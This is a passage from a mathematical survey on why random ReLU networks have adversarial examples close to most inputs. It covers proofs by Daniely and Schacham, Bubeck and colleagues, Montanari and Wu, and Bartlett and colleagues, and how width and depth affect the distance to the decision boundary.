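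The next step is to choose finitely many directions on the sphere so that every direction is within a small distance ε of one of them. *The smallest singular value of a random rectangular matrix* (Rudelson and Vershynin, 2008) shows that 2m(1 + 2/ε)^{m−1} directions are enough. The proof uses ε = c′/7, so each extra row of W multiplies this number by more than 200. The number of directions grows exponentially in m, but the probability of failure for each one is exponentially small in n, so their product is small if m is at most a small constant fraction of n.

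The proof uses the shrinking layers at this step. A small fixed ratio between successive widths would be enough here. The theorem assumes that each width is a vanishing fraction of the previous one, so the ratio eventually becomes small enough, whatever the constant is. Rudelson and Vershynin point out that the basic covering argument works only for matrices with very unequal dimensions, and they develop much finer tools for nearly square matrices.

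It remains to get from the finite cover to all directions. Let K be the image of the unit ball under the columns that are left. This set is convex, and with high probability it lies within a distance of 3 from the origin. Suppose that K misses some point z of length at most c′/2. Since K is convex, a flat plane separates it from z, so there is a unit vector u such that u·v < u·z ≤ c′/2 for every v in K. The cover contains a direction y within c′/7 of u. By the previous step, K contains a point v with y·v ≥ c′. But

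y·v = u·v + (y − u)·v ≤ c′/2 + 3c′/7 = 13c′/14,

which is less than c′. This is a contradiction, so K contains the whole ball of radius c′/2. The matrix is therefore (1/5, c)-surjective with c = c′/2.

### Why few neurons switch off nearby

The surjectivity property is useful only if at least a fifth of the neurons in every layer stay active along the whole path. To show that enough neurons do, Daniely and Schacham scale the input x to length √d, as in the previous section. Each neuron is active at x with probability one half, and few active neurons have values very close to zero. So with high probability, at least two fifths of the neurons in each layer have values above some fixed positive threshold τ.

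With high probability, each weight matrix stretches distances by at most a constant factor, and ReLU doesn't stretch them at all. So if x moves by at most a constant times √(ln d), the vector of pre-ReLU values in any layer also moves by at most a constant times √(ln d). A neuron whose value was above τ switches off only if that value falls by more than τ. If s such neurons switch off, the vector has moved by at least τ√s, so s is at most a constant times ln d. For example, if the vector moves by 5 and τ is 0.5, at most 100 of these neurons can switch off, even in a layer with a million neurons.

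This is a negligible share of a layer whose width grows much faster than ln d. At every point in the ball, at least half of the two fifths of neurons that started above the threshold are still active. Other neurons may switch on, but this only adds columns to the next matrix, which can't shrink the image of the unit ball.

### Following the gradient across the boundary

Every weight matrix is c-surjective at every point in the ball, even without the columns of the inactive neurons. Passing a vector backwards through each of the k matrices therefore multiplies its length by at least c, so ‖∇f‖ is at least c^k throughout the ball. Along gradient flow, the output falls at a rate of ‖∇f‖ per unit of distance, so it falls by at least √(ln d) over a path of length √(ln d)/c^k. For a fixed input x, the initial output is roughly Gaussian with constant variance, so when d is large, it is almost certainly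 below √(ln d) and its sign flips along the path.

The published proof doesn't address kinks, the points where the gradient of a ReLU network jumps. These could be a problem because a lower bound on the slope doesn't always ensure that a function reaches zero. For example, |t| + 0.5 has slope 1 or −1 everywhere except at t = 0, but never falls below 0.5. Surjectivity rules out such a valley, at least where all the neurons on the kink belong to the same layer. Sliding along a kink has the same effect as multiplying those neurons' columns by factors between 0 and 1. The fifth of the neurons that are firmly active are enough to keep the gradient long, whatever these factors are.

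The proof also has a gap, which is easy to close. The theorem requires only that the width of the last hidden layer grow, but the count of switching neurons requires it to grow faster than ln d. For any quantity r that tends to infinity, however slowly, the probability that |f(x)| is below r tends to 1. If r grows slowly enough that r² is much smaller than the width of the last hidden layer, r can replace √(ln d) in the proof. The number of neurons that switch off is then at most a constant times r², which is again negligible.

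The same change shows that any slowly growing factor can replace the √(ln d) in the theorem. A constant is not enough for the share of flipped networks to tend to 1, because even for a random linear function, the distance to the boundary exceeds any given multiple of ‖x‖/√d with some fixed positive probability. The abstract's simpler formula holds for a fixed share of networks, such as 99%.

The constant C is a more serious limitation. In the 2020 NeurIPS reviews, one reviewer lists its exponential growth with depth as a weakness, and the meta-reviewer warns that the paper's asymptotic notation can hide large constants. A rough calculation shows that the constant is large even with one hidden layer. In that case k is 2 and c is at most half of 0.065, so the guaranteed gradient length c² is about 0.001. The true length is about 0.7, because half the hidden neurons are active. Most of this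 gap comes from allowing for the worst possible fifth of the columns in each matrix, although the neurons active near x don't tend to be the worst ones. For d = 784, the guaranteed path is about 2,400 units long, while the input has a length of only 28. The guarantee would drop below a tenth of the input's length only at about two billion dimensions.

The last part of the proof doesn't use randomness, and Daniely and Schacham state it as a separate theorem. The theorem applies to any network whose matrices are (α, c)-surjective and don't stretch vectors too much, at any input where enough neurons are clearly active and the output isn't too large. In principle it could apply to a trained network, but checking surjectivity directly would be impractical, since there are about 5 × 10²⁰ ways to choose 20 columns out of 100.

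### A test on handwritten digits

The reviewers asked for experiments, and the published paper includes a small one. Daniely and Schacham trained networks of depth 2 to 8, with 100 neurons in every hidden layer, to tell even digits from odd ones in MNIST images. They scaled every image to a length of 28, the square root of its dimension, d = 784, so that ‖x‖/√d was 1. They used gradient descent to look for an adversarial example near each of 1,000 images.

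For most images, the gradient descent attack found a point with a different prediction a few units away. Each unit is 3.6% of the image's L2 norm, so 3 units would be 11% and 5 units would be 18%. These distances have the order of magnitude suggested by the theorem, and are far smaller than the upper bound its constants would give. They are still larger than the median of 0.67 units for a random linear function. Part of the difference may come from the attack, because gradient descent doesn't always find the nearest boundary point.

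The experiment is weak evidence for the theorem. All the images had the same number of dimensions, so it couldn't show whether the relative distance falls like 1/√d. The networks were trained, whereas the theorem is about random weights. The theorem also assumes that every layer is narrower than the one before it, which wasn't true of most of these networks. The step from 784 inputs to 100 neurons is a large reduction, but every later hidden layer also had 100 neurons. If depth counts the weight matrices, as it does in the paper's theorems, only the networks of depth 2 narrowed at every layer.

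### Equal widths and the two conjectures

The proof fails when the hidden layers have equal width. Suppose two successive layers have 100 neurons each and half the neurons in the lower one are active. ReLU deletes the columns for the inactive neurons, so the matrix between the layers has only 50 columns left. These span at most 50 of the 100 dimensions, so the image of the unit ball contains no ball of positive radius, and the lower bound on the gradient is zero. In general, the remaining matrix can be surjective only if the upper layer has no more neurons than the lower layer has active ones, which is usually about half of the lower layer's neurons.

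Even without ReLU, the argument works poorly for a square random matrix because its smallest singular value is usually small. Rudelson and Vershynin showed that this value is typically about 1/n for an n × n matrix whose entries have variance 1/n. With 100 neurons in each layer, that is around 0.01, compared with 0.64 for the 100 × 784 matrix.

These figures describe the direction that a matrix shortens most during backpropagation. The gradient at a given point involves only one vector at each layer, and a random vector is unlikely to lie close to that direction. With half the columns left, a random vector typically keeps about 70% of its length, whether or not the layers shrink. The gradient can therefore stay long in networks where surjectivity fails.

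Daniely and Schacham conjectured that their theorem holds even when the layers don't shrink. Bubeck and colleagues confirmed this for networks with one hidden layer, up to a very large width. Bartlett and colleagues extended the result to any fixed depth, and Montanari and Wu removed the upper limit on the width. Daniely and Schacham also conjectured that a similar result holds for convolutional networks, and Daniely proved a version of it for random ReLU networks five years later.

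## Does the result hold when layers are wider than the input?

The proof for shrinking layers doesn't apply to a hidden layer of 1,000 neurons whose input is a 28×28 (784-pixel) image. Bubeck and colleagues, and later Montanari and Wu, extended the result to such wide layers using different methods.

The result also holds when layers are wider than the input. A wider layer has more neurons that can switch on or off near the input, and every switch bends the function. Enough bending could stop the output from reaching zero, but the proofs show that the bending stays small because each neuron in a wide layer contributes less to the output.

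### One gradient step

Bubeck and colleagues study two-layer networks, which have one hidden layer and two sets of weights:

f(x) = (1/√N) · (a₁σ(w₁·x) + … + a_N σ(w_N·x)).

N is the width of the hidden layer. The entries of each wᵢ are independent Gaussians with variance 1/d, and each output weight aᵢ is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The proofs also work for Gaussian output weights, with minor changes. As before, the input x has length √d, so each wᵢ·x is a standard normal variable. For ReLU, the mean square of the output and the mean squared length of the gradient are both ½. Neither depends on d or N, so by a linear estimate the boundary is about one unit from x at every width.

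The attack computes the gradient at x once and takes a single straight step, against the gradient if f(x) is positive and along it if f(x) is negative. Bubeck and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − p, a step no longer than a constant times √log(1/p) flips the sign. The conditions depend on the activation function, and C stands for a constant that may differ from line to line:

- for a smooth activation, whose slope is bounded and changes at a bounded rate, N ≥ C log³(1/p) and d ≥ C log(N/p) log(1/p);
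- for ReLU, N ≥ C log⁶(d) log(1/p), d ≥ C log³(d) log(1/p) and d/log d ≥ C log⁴(N) log(1/p).

Both sets of conditions allow the width to grow as fast as any power of d, and for ReLU it can grow almost as fast as e^(d^0.24). The lower limit on the width depends on log⁶ d, which is larger than d until d reaches about 24 million.

Daniely and Schacham's gradient flow keeps recomputing the gradient as the point moves. Here a single step is enough because the gradient hardly changes along the way, which is the third condition described earlier. According to Bubeck and colleagues' outline of the argument, the step can be any length between some constant and a small multiple of √d. An attacker therefore needs to know the sign of the output but not the distance to the boundary.

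Bubeck and colleagues point out that training on adversarial examples can make a network fairly resistant to one-step attacks, while attacks with many steps still succeed. Their theorems are about networks with random weights and don't explain why the two kinds of attack differ in success.

### Three scales

Bubeck and colleagues describe the function near x at different scales. At the *macroscopic* scale, perturbations are about as long as the input, √d, and the function may be very complicated. At the *mesoscopic* scale, perturbations are much shorter than √d, and the function is almost linear. The output changes sign at this scale, at a distance of about 1 from x. ReLU networks also have a *microscopic* scale, with perturbations much shorter than 1, where the kinks of individual neurons matter.

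For smooth activations, the near-linearity follows from the second derivative. In the direction of a unit vector v, it equals

(1/√N) · Σ aᵢ (wᵢ·v)² σ″(wᵢ·x).

Each (wᵢ·v)² is about 1/d. The signs aᵢ are random, so the N terms add up to only about √N/d, and the whole expression is about 1/d. Even if an attacker picks the direction with the most curvature, the second derivative is at most about 1/√d, up to logarithmic factors. Over a distance R, the gradient therefore changes by at most about R/√d, which is small compared with the gradient's length whenever R is much smaller than √d.

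This calculation fails for ReLU because the second derivative is zero inside each linear region and undefined at the kinks, so it can't be used to measure how much the gradient changes between regions. Bubeck and colleagues instead count the neurons that change state.

### Counting the neurons that switch

If x moves by one unit in a direction perpendicular to x and chosen independently of the weights, it rotates by about 1/√d radians. Each neuron then switches on or off with probability of about 1/(π√d). For a 28×28 image, this probability is 1.1%, so about 114 neurons switch in a layer of 10,000.

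Each switch adds or removes one term of the gradient, aᵢwᵢ/√N, whose length is about 1/√N. Because the signs are random, s switches change the gradient by only about √(s/N). In the example this is 0.11, or 15% of the gradient's typical length of 0.71. Doubling the width N also doubles s, so the gradient changes by the same amount. For a 224×224 colour image the change is only 4%.

The three-condition argument needs this to hold for every displacement in a ball at once, including those chosen to cause the most change. Like Daniely and Schacham, Bubeck and colleagues check a finite grid of points and then deal with the gaps between them. The gaps are easy to handle with smooth activations because the gradient can't change much over a very short distance. A ReLU network's gradient can change abruptly over even the shortest distance, so Bubeck and colleagues need a separate bound at that scale.

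They show that, around every grid point, at most 4d neurons can switch within a ball of tiny radius ε. The chance that a particular neuron can switch inside one such ball is about 2ε. The chance that some set of 4d neurons can all do so is therefore at most about (2Nε)^(4d). The grid covers pairs of vectors, a displacement and a direction in which to measure the gradient's change, so it has about (10R/ε)^(2d) points, where R is the radius of the large ball. Multiplying the two numbers gives

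(40RN²ε)^(2d),

which is negligible if ε is about 1/N⁴. The number 4d works because it is larger than the 2d dimensions of the grid, so the probability shrinks faster than the number of grid points grows.

Any 4d neurons together contribute at most about √(d/N) to the gradient, up to a logarithmic factor. This bound is small when the layer width N is much larger than the input dimension d, but useless when N is close to d, because the 4d neurons could then be the entire layer. The first version of the paper therefore required N ≥ C d log² d for ReLU. Daniely and Schacham's theorem requires N to be a vanishing fraction of d, so neither result covered widths close to d. The published version covers them with a second proof, which refines Daniely and Schacham's argument and applies to widths between about log⁶ d and d log³ d.

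With its explicit constants, the proof for wide layers needs an impractically large d. Even for a perturbation of length 1, the bound on the gradient's change falls below the guaranteed gradient length of ¼ only when d reaches about 10²⁴. One reason is that the proof bounds the effect of the switches with an inequality that loses a square root, so the bound shrinks like d^(−1/8), up to logarithms, rather than like d^(−1/4), as in the estimate above for a single displacement.

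### One direction for every input

The gradient depends on the input, but Bubeck and colleagues note that, for ReLU, a step along the fixed vector

u = (1/√N) · (a₁w₁ + … + a_N w_N)

would also work. The same perturbation can then flip the output at many different inputs, which makes it a *universal* perturbation.

The reason is that max(0, t) = t/2 + |t|/2. Applying this to every neuron splits the network into two parts:

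f(x) = ½ u·x + (1/(2√N)) · Σ aᵢ|wᵢ·x|.

The first part is linear, so its gradient is u/2 at every input. The gradient of the second part depends on x, but at any input chosen in advance it is nearly perpendicular to u. A step along u therefore changes the first part steadily and hardly affects the second.

The vector u has length about 1, so moving against it lowers the output at a rate of about ½, compared with about 0.71 for moving against the gradient. The universal step therefore has to be about 1.4 times as long to have the same effect. If the local linear approximation holds, a universal step of length 3 flips about 97% of positive outputs, averaged over random networks, compared with 99.7% for a gradient step of the same length. Inputs with a negative output need the opposite step, so an attacker needs two perturbations, u and −u, to cover both classes.

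This depends on the activation function. A network that used |t| instead of ReLU would have no linear part, and u would be no better than a random direction.

Researchers have also found universal perturbations for trained networks, and some of these work on several different networks. The vector u accounts for perturbations that work across inputs, but not for ones that work across networks. It is made from the weights of one network, and the corresponding vector for an independently drawn network is nearly perpendicular to it.

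### Measured step sizes

Bubeck and colleagues also tested the one-step attack on random ReLU networks of many sizes. For each combination of input dimension d and width, they drew 100 networks and tried 100 random inputs of length √d on each. They searched for the smallest η for which adding η∇f(x) to the input x flips the sign of f(x), and stopped if |η| reached 20.

The average smallest multiplier and the average gradient length both stayed roughly constant as d and N varied. The step therefore stayed about the same length while the input's length grew like √d, as the theorem predicts. When d and N were both above 50, the attack flipped all 10,000 samples. Networks with up to six hidden layers behaved similarly, although they had to be larger before the attack flipped every sample.

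The 100% success rate is weaker evidence than it looks, because the search allowed very long steps. With a gradient of length 0.71, a multiplier of 20 gives a step of length about 14. An input with 50 coordinates has length about 7, so the attack could move it by twice its own length. The constant average step is more informative, and it also suggests that the proof requires very large dimensions because its bounds are loose rather than because of how the networks behave.

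### Removing the upper limit on width

Bubeck and colleagues left open the case where the width N is exponential in d. Their grid has to become finer as the layer gets wider, so their bounds depend on log N and become useless once log N is comparable to d. They expected such networks to behave like the infinitely wide Gaussian process limit. For polynomial activations, this limit is a spin glass, a type of random function, and known results about spin glasses suggested that adversarial examples would persist.

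Montanari and Wu found the limit on width puzzling because it left open whether exponentially wide networks are more robust than narrower ones, even though the two generalise similarly. They proved that exponentially wide networks are just as vulnerable, using the same one-step attack but analysing it differently.

Their method, *Gaussian conditioning*, is easiest to see in a calculation of the gradient. Write gᵢ = wᵢ·x for the value that neuron i receives. Montanari and Wu draw the output weights aᵢ from a Gaussian with variance 1/N, so the factor 1/√N is no longer needed. The gradient is then

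∇f(x) = Σ cᵢwᵢ, where cᵢ = aᵢσ′(gᵢ).

Each coefficient cᵢ depends on the vector wᵢ, because wᵢ determines whether the neuron is active. If the coefficients were independent of the vectors, we could treat the coefficients as fixed, and this sum of independent Gaussian vectors would itself be Gaussian, with variance Σcᵢ²/d in each coordinate.

It depends on only one component of wᵢ, though. Split the vector into a part along x and a part perpendicular to x:

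wᵢ = (gᵢ/d) x + wᵢ⊥.

Perpendicular components of a Gaussian vector with independent, equally variable coordinates are independent of each other. Knowing gᵢ therefore reveals nothing about wᵢ⊥. We can fix all the gᵢ and aᵢ, which determine the coefficients, and still treat every wᵢ⊥ as a fresh random draw. This gives

∇f(x) = (1/d)(Σ cᵢgᵢ) x + √(Σcᵢ²/d) · z,

where z is a standard Gaussian vector in the d − 1 directions perpendicular to x.

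This formula is exact at any width. For ReLU, cᵢgᵢ = aᵢσ(gᵢ), so the first sum is f(x), and Σcᵢ² is close to ½ in a wide layer. For a 28×28 image, the part of the gradient along x typically has a length of about 0.025 and the perpendicular part about 0.71.

### Why one line is enough

To find the output after the attack, Montanari and Wu apply the same idea again. Suppose that f(x) is positive and the attack subtracts s∇f(x) from the input, where s is a positive number. Neuron i then receives approximately

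(1 − μ)gᵢ − scᵢ − γuᵢ

instead of gᵢ, where uᵢ is a fresh standard normal variable. For ReLU, μ is about sf(x)/d and γ is about s/√(2d), so both are small when d is large.

The term scᵢ is a systematic push that lowers the output, and γuᵢ is noise. In a very wide layer, the noise at any single neuron is much larger than the push. With d = 784, a million hidden neurons and s = 2, the push on an active neuron is typically about 0.002 and the noise about 0.05. But the pushes all lower the output, and together they lower it by sΣcᵢ², or about 1. Because the noise has random signs, it changes the output by only about 0.04 in total.

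The output after the step is therefore close to f(x) − s/2, and the sign flips if f(x) is below s/2. In the limit of large d and N, a step of length r flips the sign with the same probability as for a random linear function, which is 68% for r = 1, 95% for r = 2 and 99.7% for r = 3.

Bubeck and colleagues prove that the gradient is nearly constant throughout a ball. But the attack moves along only one line through that ball, and it succeeds if the output at the end of the line has the opposite sign. Montanari and Wu therefore prove only that the function is approximately linear in the direction of the gradient. The gradient depends on the same weights as the function, so they can't treat its direction as fixed in advance. They use Gaussian conditioning to separate the part of the weights that determines the direction from the part that is still random.

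The width no longer matters because the change in the output depends on the attack through only three numbers: μ, γ and the size of the push. These numbers depend on the weights, so the proof still has to control all their possible values at once. But a three-dimensional grid is enough for this, whereas Bubeck and colleagues' grid has 2d dimensions and becomes finer as N grows.

Unlike linearity throughout a ball, the weaker linearity along the gradient does not rule out a much shorter path to the boundary in another direction, and it does not guarantee that the universal step works. For two-layer ReLU networks, Geuchen and colleagues' Lipschitz bound partly addresses the first problem by ruling out much shorter typical distances to the boundary at any width.

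### How wide is wide enough, and how likely is a flip?

Montanari and Wu's main result for two-layer networks, Theorem 2.1, covers any continuous, non-constant activation whose derivative exists and is continuous almost everywhere and grows no faster than a polynomial. If the width grows with d, at any rate, there are step sizes for which the perturbation becomes negligible relative to the input and the probability of a sign flip tends to 1. These step sizes can grow arbitrarily slowly.

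The result requires the width to tend to infinity, although later papers describe it as having no restriction on width. The output of a ReLU network with a single hidden neuron never changes sign, because it is a non-negative number times a fixed weight. With N hidden neurons, the output weights all have the same sign with probability 2^(1−N), and no perturbation can then turn a positive output negative or the reverse. This happens in 6% of networks with five hidden neurons and 0.2% of those with ten.

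Theorem 2.1 gives an explicit bound on the length of the perturbation but doesn't say how quickly the probability of success approaches 1. The proof uses a version of the central limit theorem that gives no rate of convergence. In a separate theorem, Montanari and Wu obtain a rate for activations with bounded slope, including ReLU. A longer step can make part of the failure probability as small as one likes, if d and N are large enough. The bound on the rest includes a constant times

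d^(−1/4) + N^(−1/4),

which no choice of step length can reduce.

The bound shrinks slowly as d and N grow. If the constant were 4, both d and N would have to exceed about 400 billion for the bound to fall below 1%. Bubeck and colleagues' theorem is stronger in this respect for the widths it covers, because lowering the failure probability p lengthens the step only in proportion to √log(1/p).

| Result for two-layer networks | Activation | Width N | Share of networks that may resist |
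|---|---|---|---|
| Daniely and Schacham | ReLU | grows, but is a vanishing fraction of d | tends to 0 |
| Bubeck and colleagues | smooth | at least C log³(1/p), less than exponential in d | at most p |
| Bubeck and colleagues | ReLU | from C log⁶(d) log(1/p) to about e^(d^0.24) | at most p |
| Montanari and Wu, Theorem 2.1 | slope grows at most polynomially | grows at any rate | tends to 0 at an unknown rate |
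| Montanari and Wu, explicit version | bounded slope | above a fixed threshold | a chosen share plus terms including d^(−1/4) and N^(−1/4) |

Montanari and Wu also extend the qualitative result to networks with several hidden layers. They assume a fixed number of layers, widths that all tend to infinity with d, Gaussian weights and no biases. The widths can grow at completely different rates, and different layers can use different activations. The proof shows, layer by layer, that the attack slightly rescales each layer's values, shifts them systematically and adds noise. In their 2026 account of the field, Daniely and Mehalel list no later improvement on the width condition for fully connected networks.

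### Other weights and biases

All these proofs use Gaussian weights in the first layer, mainly because a Gaussian vector has no preferred direction. Other distributions share this property, including that of random orthogonal matrices, another common choice for initial weights. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (Daniely, 2025) proves a theorem for any first layer whose distribution stays the same when the input space is rotated. For such a layer, drawing the weights at random has the same effect as rotating the input at random and keeping the network fixed.

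The theorem places no restriction on width or depth, and the later layers can have any weights that don't depend on the first layer. But it requires odd activations, which satisfy σ(−t) = −σ(t), so it excludes ReLU. For a fully connected network with an even number of inputs, the output is zero or changes sign within a distance of τ‖x‖/√(d − 2) with probability at least 1 − 2e^(−τ²/32). Guaranteeing a probability of 95% requires τ of about 10.9, which makes the distance 39% of the input's length for a 28×28 image and 2.8% for a 224×224 colour image. Daniely also covers ReLU networks of constant depth, but only with Gaussian weights and with an extra logarithmic factor in the distance. Neither theorem provides a way to find the perturbation.

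Weights with independent non-Gaussian entries, such as random signs, have preferred directions. *Wide neural networks with general weights* (2026) shows that, at a single input, the distribution of a wide network's output approaches a Gaussian at a rate of 1/√N. This supports the first of the three conditions, that the output isn't too large. It doesn't establish a sign flip, because that involves a second input whose position depends on the weights.

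Biases raise a different problem. Bubeck and colleagues treat the hidden neurons' biases as weights on an extra input coordinate with a fixed value, and remove the part of the perturbation that would change this coordinate. The perturbation is then small relative to the extended input. The extra coordinate makes almost no difference if it is about as large as the others. But if it is a hundred times the L2 norm of the rest of the input, a perturbation can be small relative to the extended input and still large relative to the real one.

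Dirksen and colleagues show that adding biases to a ReLU network never reduces its Lipschitz constant. Far from the origin, the biases become negligible and the network behaves like its bias-free version, so somewhere it is at least as steep as that version, though possibly far from the input in question. A large output bias can also move the decision boundary away from the input without changing any slope. If the output without biases is typically about 0.7 and the output bias is 20, the perturbation has to change the output by about 20 instead of 0.7. In a two-layer network, whose slope is bounded by a constant at this scale, this requires a much larger perturbation. A theorem that guarantees a sign flip at a distance of about ‖x‖/√d therefore has to limit the size of the biases.

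## What does depth change?

Bartlett and colleagues proved in 2021 that small perturbations can still change the predictions of a wide random ReLU network with a few more layers, but can almost never change those of a network with an enormous number of layers. The extremely deep networks are robust only because they give nearly the same output for every input vector of a given length.

### The theorem for a fixed number of layers

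Consider a network with ℓ hidden layers, Gaussian weights and no biases. Let d_min and d_max be the smallest and largest of its layer widths, counting the input dimension d as one of them. As before, fix a nonzero input x and then draw the weights. Theorem 1.1 requires

d_min ≥ c₁(log d_max)^(c₂) · log(1/p).

Then, with probability at least 1 − p, a single step along the gradient line reverses the sign of the output and makes it at least as large in magnitude as before. The relative size of the step is at most

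c₃√(log(1/p)/d).

The constants depend on the depth ℓ as c₂ = C₂ℓ, c₁ = (C₁ℓ)^(c₂) and c₃ = C₃^ℓ, where C₁, C₂ and C₃ are fixed numbers. The step in the published proof is longer than the one used here by a factor of log d, but the same argument works if a constant replaces that factor.

The layer widths may increase or decrease in any order. The condition holds for large enough networks if each width is at most a fixed power of every other width. The theorem therefore covers hidden layers of equal width, where the surjectivity proof for shrinking layers fails.

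### Splitting the change in the gradient

The proof shows that the gradient hardly changes in a ball around x. In a deep network, a neuron that switches on or off in one layer also changes the input to every later layer, so Bartlett and colleagues separate the effects layer by layer.

With two hidden layers, the gradient is

∇f(x) = W₃D₂(x)W₂D₁(x)W₁,

where D₁(x) and D₂(x) are diagonal matrices with a 1 for each active neuron and a 0 for each inactive one. The difference between the gradients at x and at a nearby point y is

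W₃D₂(x)W₂[D₁(x) − D₁(y)]W₁ + W₃[D₂(x) − D₂(y)]W₂D₁(y)W₁.

The bracket in the first term is nonzero only for neurons in the first hidden layer that switch on or off between x and y. The bracket in the second term is nonzero only for such neurons in the second hidden layer. Multiplying out the brackets gives four products, and the two middle ones cancel. With ℓ hidden layers, there are ℓ such terms.

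In every term, the layers above the switching neurons use their activation pattern at x, and the layers below use theirs at y. Because x is fixed, the layers above together produce a vector with a uniformly random direction, like the full gradient at x. Only the layers below need a bound that holds for every y in the ball at once.

### Why the narrowest earlier layer matters

To get such a bound, Bartlett and colleagues check a finite grid of points, as in the two-layer proof. In a network with 784 inputs and hidden layers of 1,000, 50 and 100 neurons, the probability that the last hidden layer behaves very atypically at any single grid point is exponentially small in 100. That probability is still too large to offset the number of grid points, which is exponential in 784.

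Everything that reaches the last hidden layer has passed through the 50 neurons before it, so a grid in 50 dimensions is enough. Bartlett and colleagues call a layer a bottleneck if it is narrower than all the earlier ones, and they start a new grid at each bottleneck.

A bottleneck also makes the network more sensitive. Suppose the input has L2 norm 28 and the first hidden layer has 50 neurons. Before ReLU, the layer's values form a vector of norm about √50, or 7. A unit step in a random direction changes this vector by about 0.25, or 3.6% of its norm, which is the same relative change as in the input. A unit step along the gradient changes it by about 1, or 14%. Roughly 4% of the neurons in the next layer then switch on or off, compared with about 1% for the random step. The proof therefore guarantees near-linearity in a ball whose radius is proportional to √d_min, apart from logarithmic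 factors.

For each layer, let b be the width of the narrowest layer before it, counting the input. The proof treats the layer differently depending on how its own width compares with b:

- If the layer is not much wider than b, the proof counts switching neurons as Daniely and Schacham did. Only a tiny share of them switch. The vector from the layers above is spread evenly over all the neurons, so little of it falls on those few. The layers below can stretch what is left by a factor of up to about √(width/b), which is not enough to make the term large.
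- If the layer is much wider than b, that factor can be enormous. The proof then uses the random signs of the switching neurons' contributions, which mostly cancel, as Bubeck and colleagues did. Between neighbouring grid points at most 4b neurons can switch, a small share of such a wide layer.

### The size of network the proof needs

The proof assumes that the smallest width, d_min, is at least (Cℓ log d_max)^(240ℓ) · log(1/p), where d_max is the largest width and C is some constant. With one hidden layer, C = 1 and d_max = 1,000, the first factor is already above 10^200, so no network of that size qualifies. If all the widths are equal, still with one hidden layer and C = 1, they have to be at least about 10^781.

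The bound on the step is also loose because of its factor of 4^ℓ, which is about a million for ten hidden layers. Even without the other constants, the bound would fall below a tenth of the input's length only if the input had at least about 10^14 dimensions.

The theorem therefore applies in the limit, as does Montanari and Wu's version for several hidden layers, which gives no explicit rate. For networks of practical size, the evidence comes from experiments, such as the one-step attacks that Bubeck and colleagues ran on random networks with up to six hidden layers.

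### Extremely deep networks are nearly constant

Theorem 3.1 in the same paper is about networks with at least d³ hidden layers, all of the same width k, where k lies between (ℓd)^20 and e^(√ℓ). If d is large enough, then with probability at least 0.9, every pair of inputs x and y of length 1 satisfies

|f(x) − f(y)| / |f(x)| ≤ C√(log d/d).

Once the right-hand side is below 1, all these outputs have the same sign. Since f(αx) = αf(x) for every α > 0, this is true for inputs of any length. The output is roughly a constant times ‖x‖, and no perturbation can change its sign.

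For a 28×28 image, d³ is about 480 million layers, each with at least 10^231 neurons. These figures are only illustrative, because at a depth of d³ the constants in the published proof require d to be about 14 billion.

The outputs become equal because each layer makes its inputs more alike. If two vectors at an angle θ enter a very wide random ReLU layer, they leave it at an angle θ′ with

cos θ′ = (sin θ)/π + (1 − θ/π) cos θ.

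For perpendicular inputs, sin θ = 1 and cos θ = 0, so cos θ′ = 1/π ≈ 0.318 and θ′ is 71.4°. Putting this angle back into the formula gives 60.4° after the second layer. ReLU produces no negative values, so all its outputs lie in the same orthant, and even two opposite inputs come out only 90° apart.

| Hidden layers | Angle between inputs that start 90° apart |
|---|---|
| 1 | 71.4° |
| 2 | 60.4° |
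| 3 | 52.8° |
| 5 | 42.6° |
| 10 | 29.4° |
| 100 | 4.9° |
| 1,000 | 0.5° |

When the angle θ between two inputs' activations is small, each layer reduces it by about θ²/(3π), so after a large number of layers ℓ it is about 3π/ℓ radians. The last row of weights then gives almost the same output for all inputs of equal norm.

The angle shrinks faster in networks of finite width. In *Depth Degeneracy in Neural Networks*, Jakub and Nica (2023) found that a layer of n neurons typically shrinks a small angle by a further factor of about 1 − 1/n. Over 1,000 layers of 100 neurons each, these factors multiply to about 1/22,000. Their formula matched their simulations of 5,000 networks of width 256 much better than the infinite-width formula did.

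A classifier that gives every input the same label is robust, but it is right only half the time on a balanced two-class task. A network can behave this way with far fewer than d³ layers. Francazi, Lucchi and Baity-Jesi (2023), in *Initial Guessing Bias*, proved that architecture alone can make an untrained network put every input in one class, even without biases. Depth, the activation function and data preprocessing all affect how strongly this happens.

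Training doesn't always fix the problem. Jakub and Nica trained 45 architectures on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images. Architectures with smaller predicted angles at initialisation tended to have lower test accuracy. They trained for only one pass through the data, so longer training might remove some of this gap. But *Deep Information Propagation* (2016) gives a reason to expect such a gap in very deep networks, because a network is hard to train if differences between inputs die out before the last layer.

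### Between a few layers and d³

Bartlett and colleagues left open how sensitivity declines between constant depth and polynomial depth. The linear estimate of the distance to the decision boundary doesn't help, because it is the same at every depth. It is wrong for very deep networks, because the gradient changes before the output reaches zero.

The angle formula gives a rough idea of when this starts to happen in infinitely wide networks. If two inputs reach a layer at an angle θ, each neuron differs in state between them with probability θ/π. The layer therefore multiplies the correlation between the gradients at the two inputs by 1 − θ/π. The angle shrinks from layer to layer, and for a small starting angle θ the product over ℓ layers is about

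(1 + ℓθ/(3π))⁻³.

When two points are 2.4% of the input's length apart, the correlation is 0.93 with ten hidden layers, 0.51 with a hundred and 0.02 with a thousand.

A step against the gradient can then lower a positive output by at most about 1.4√d/ℓ standard deviations, however long the step is. For d = 784 this is 39/ℓ. The best step along the gradient would flip the predictions of almost all networks with ten hidden layers, about 30% of those with a hundred and 3% of those with a thousand. For a 224×224 colour image, it would still flip the predictions of about 41% of networks with a thousand layers.

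Vulnerability probably starts to disappear when the depth is around √d, long before it reaches d³. This is a heuristic estimate for infinitely wide networks. An attacker who can choose any direction should do only slightly better, since Dudley's theorem suggests the extra gain is at most logarithmic in depth, up to a constant.

Di Lillo, Marinucci and colleagues (2025), in *Fractal and Regular Geometry of Deep Neural Networks*, calculated the expected size of the decision boundary on a sphere of inputs for infinitely wide networks. For ReLU networks without biases, it is the same at every depth and equals the size of the sphere's equator, which is the boundary of a linear function. Because this is an average over networks and most very deep networks have no boundary, the few that have one must have a very long and winding one.

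*Phase Transitions in the Fluctuations of Functionals of Random Neural Networks* (Di Lillo, Maini and Marinucci, 2026) describes ReLU as a borderline case in which the output converges to a constant as depth grows, but its slopes don't converge. The variations that remain are steep but very small.

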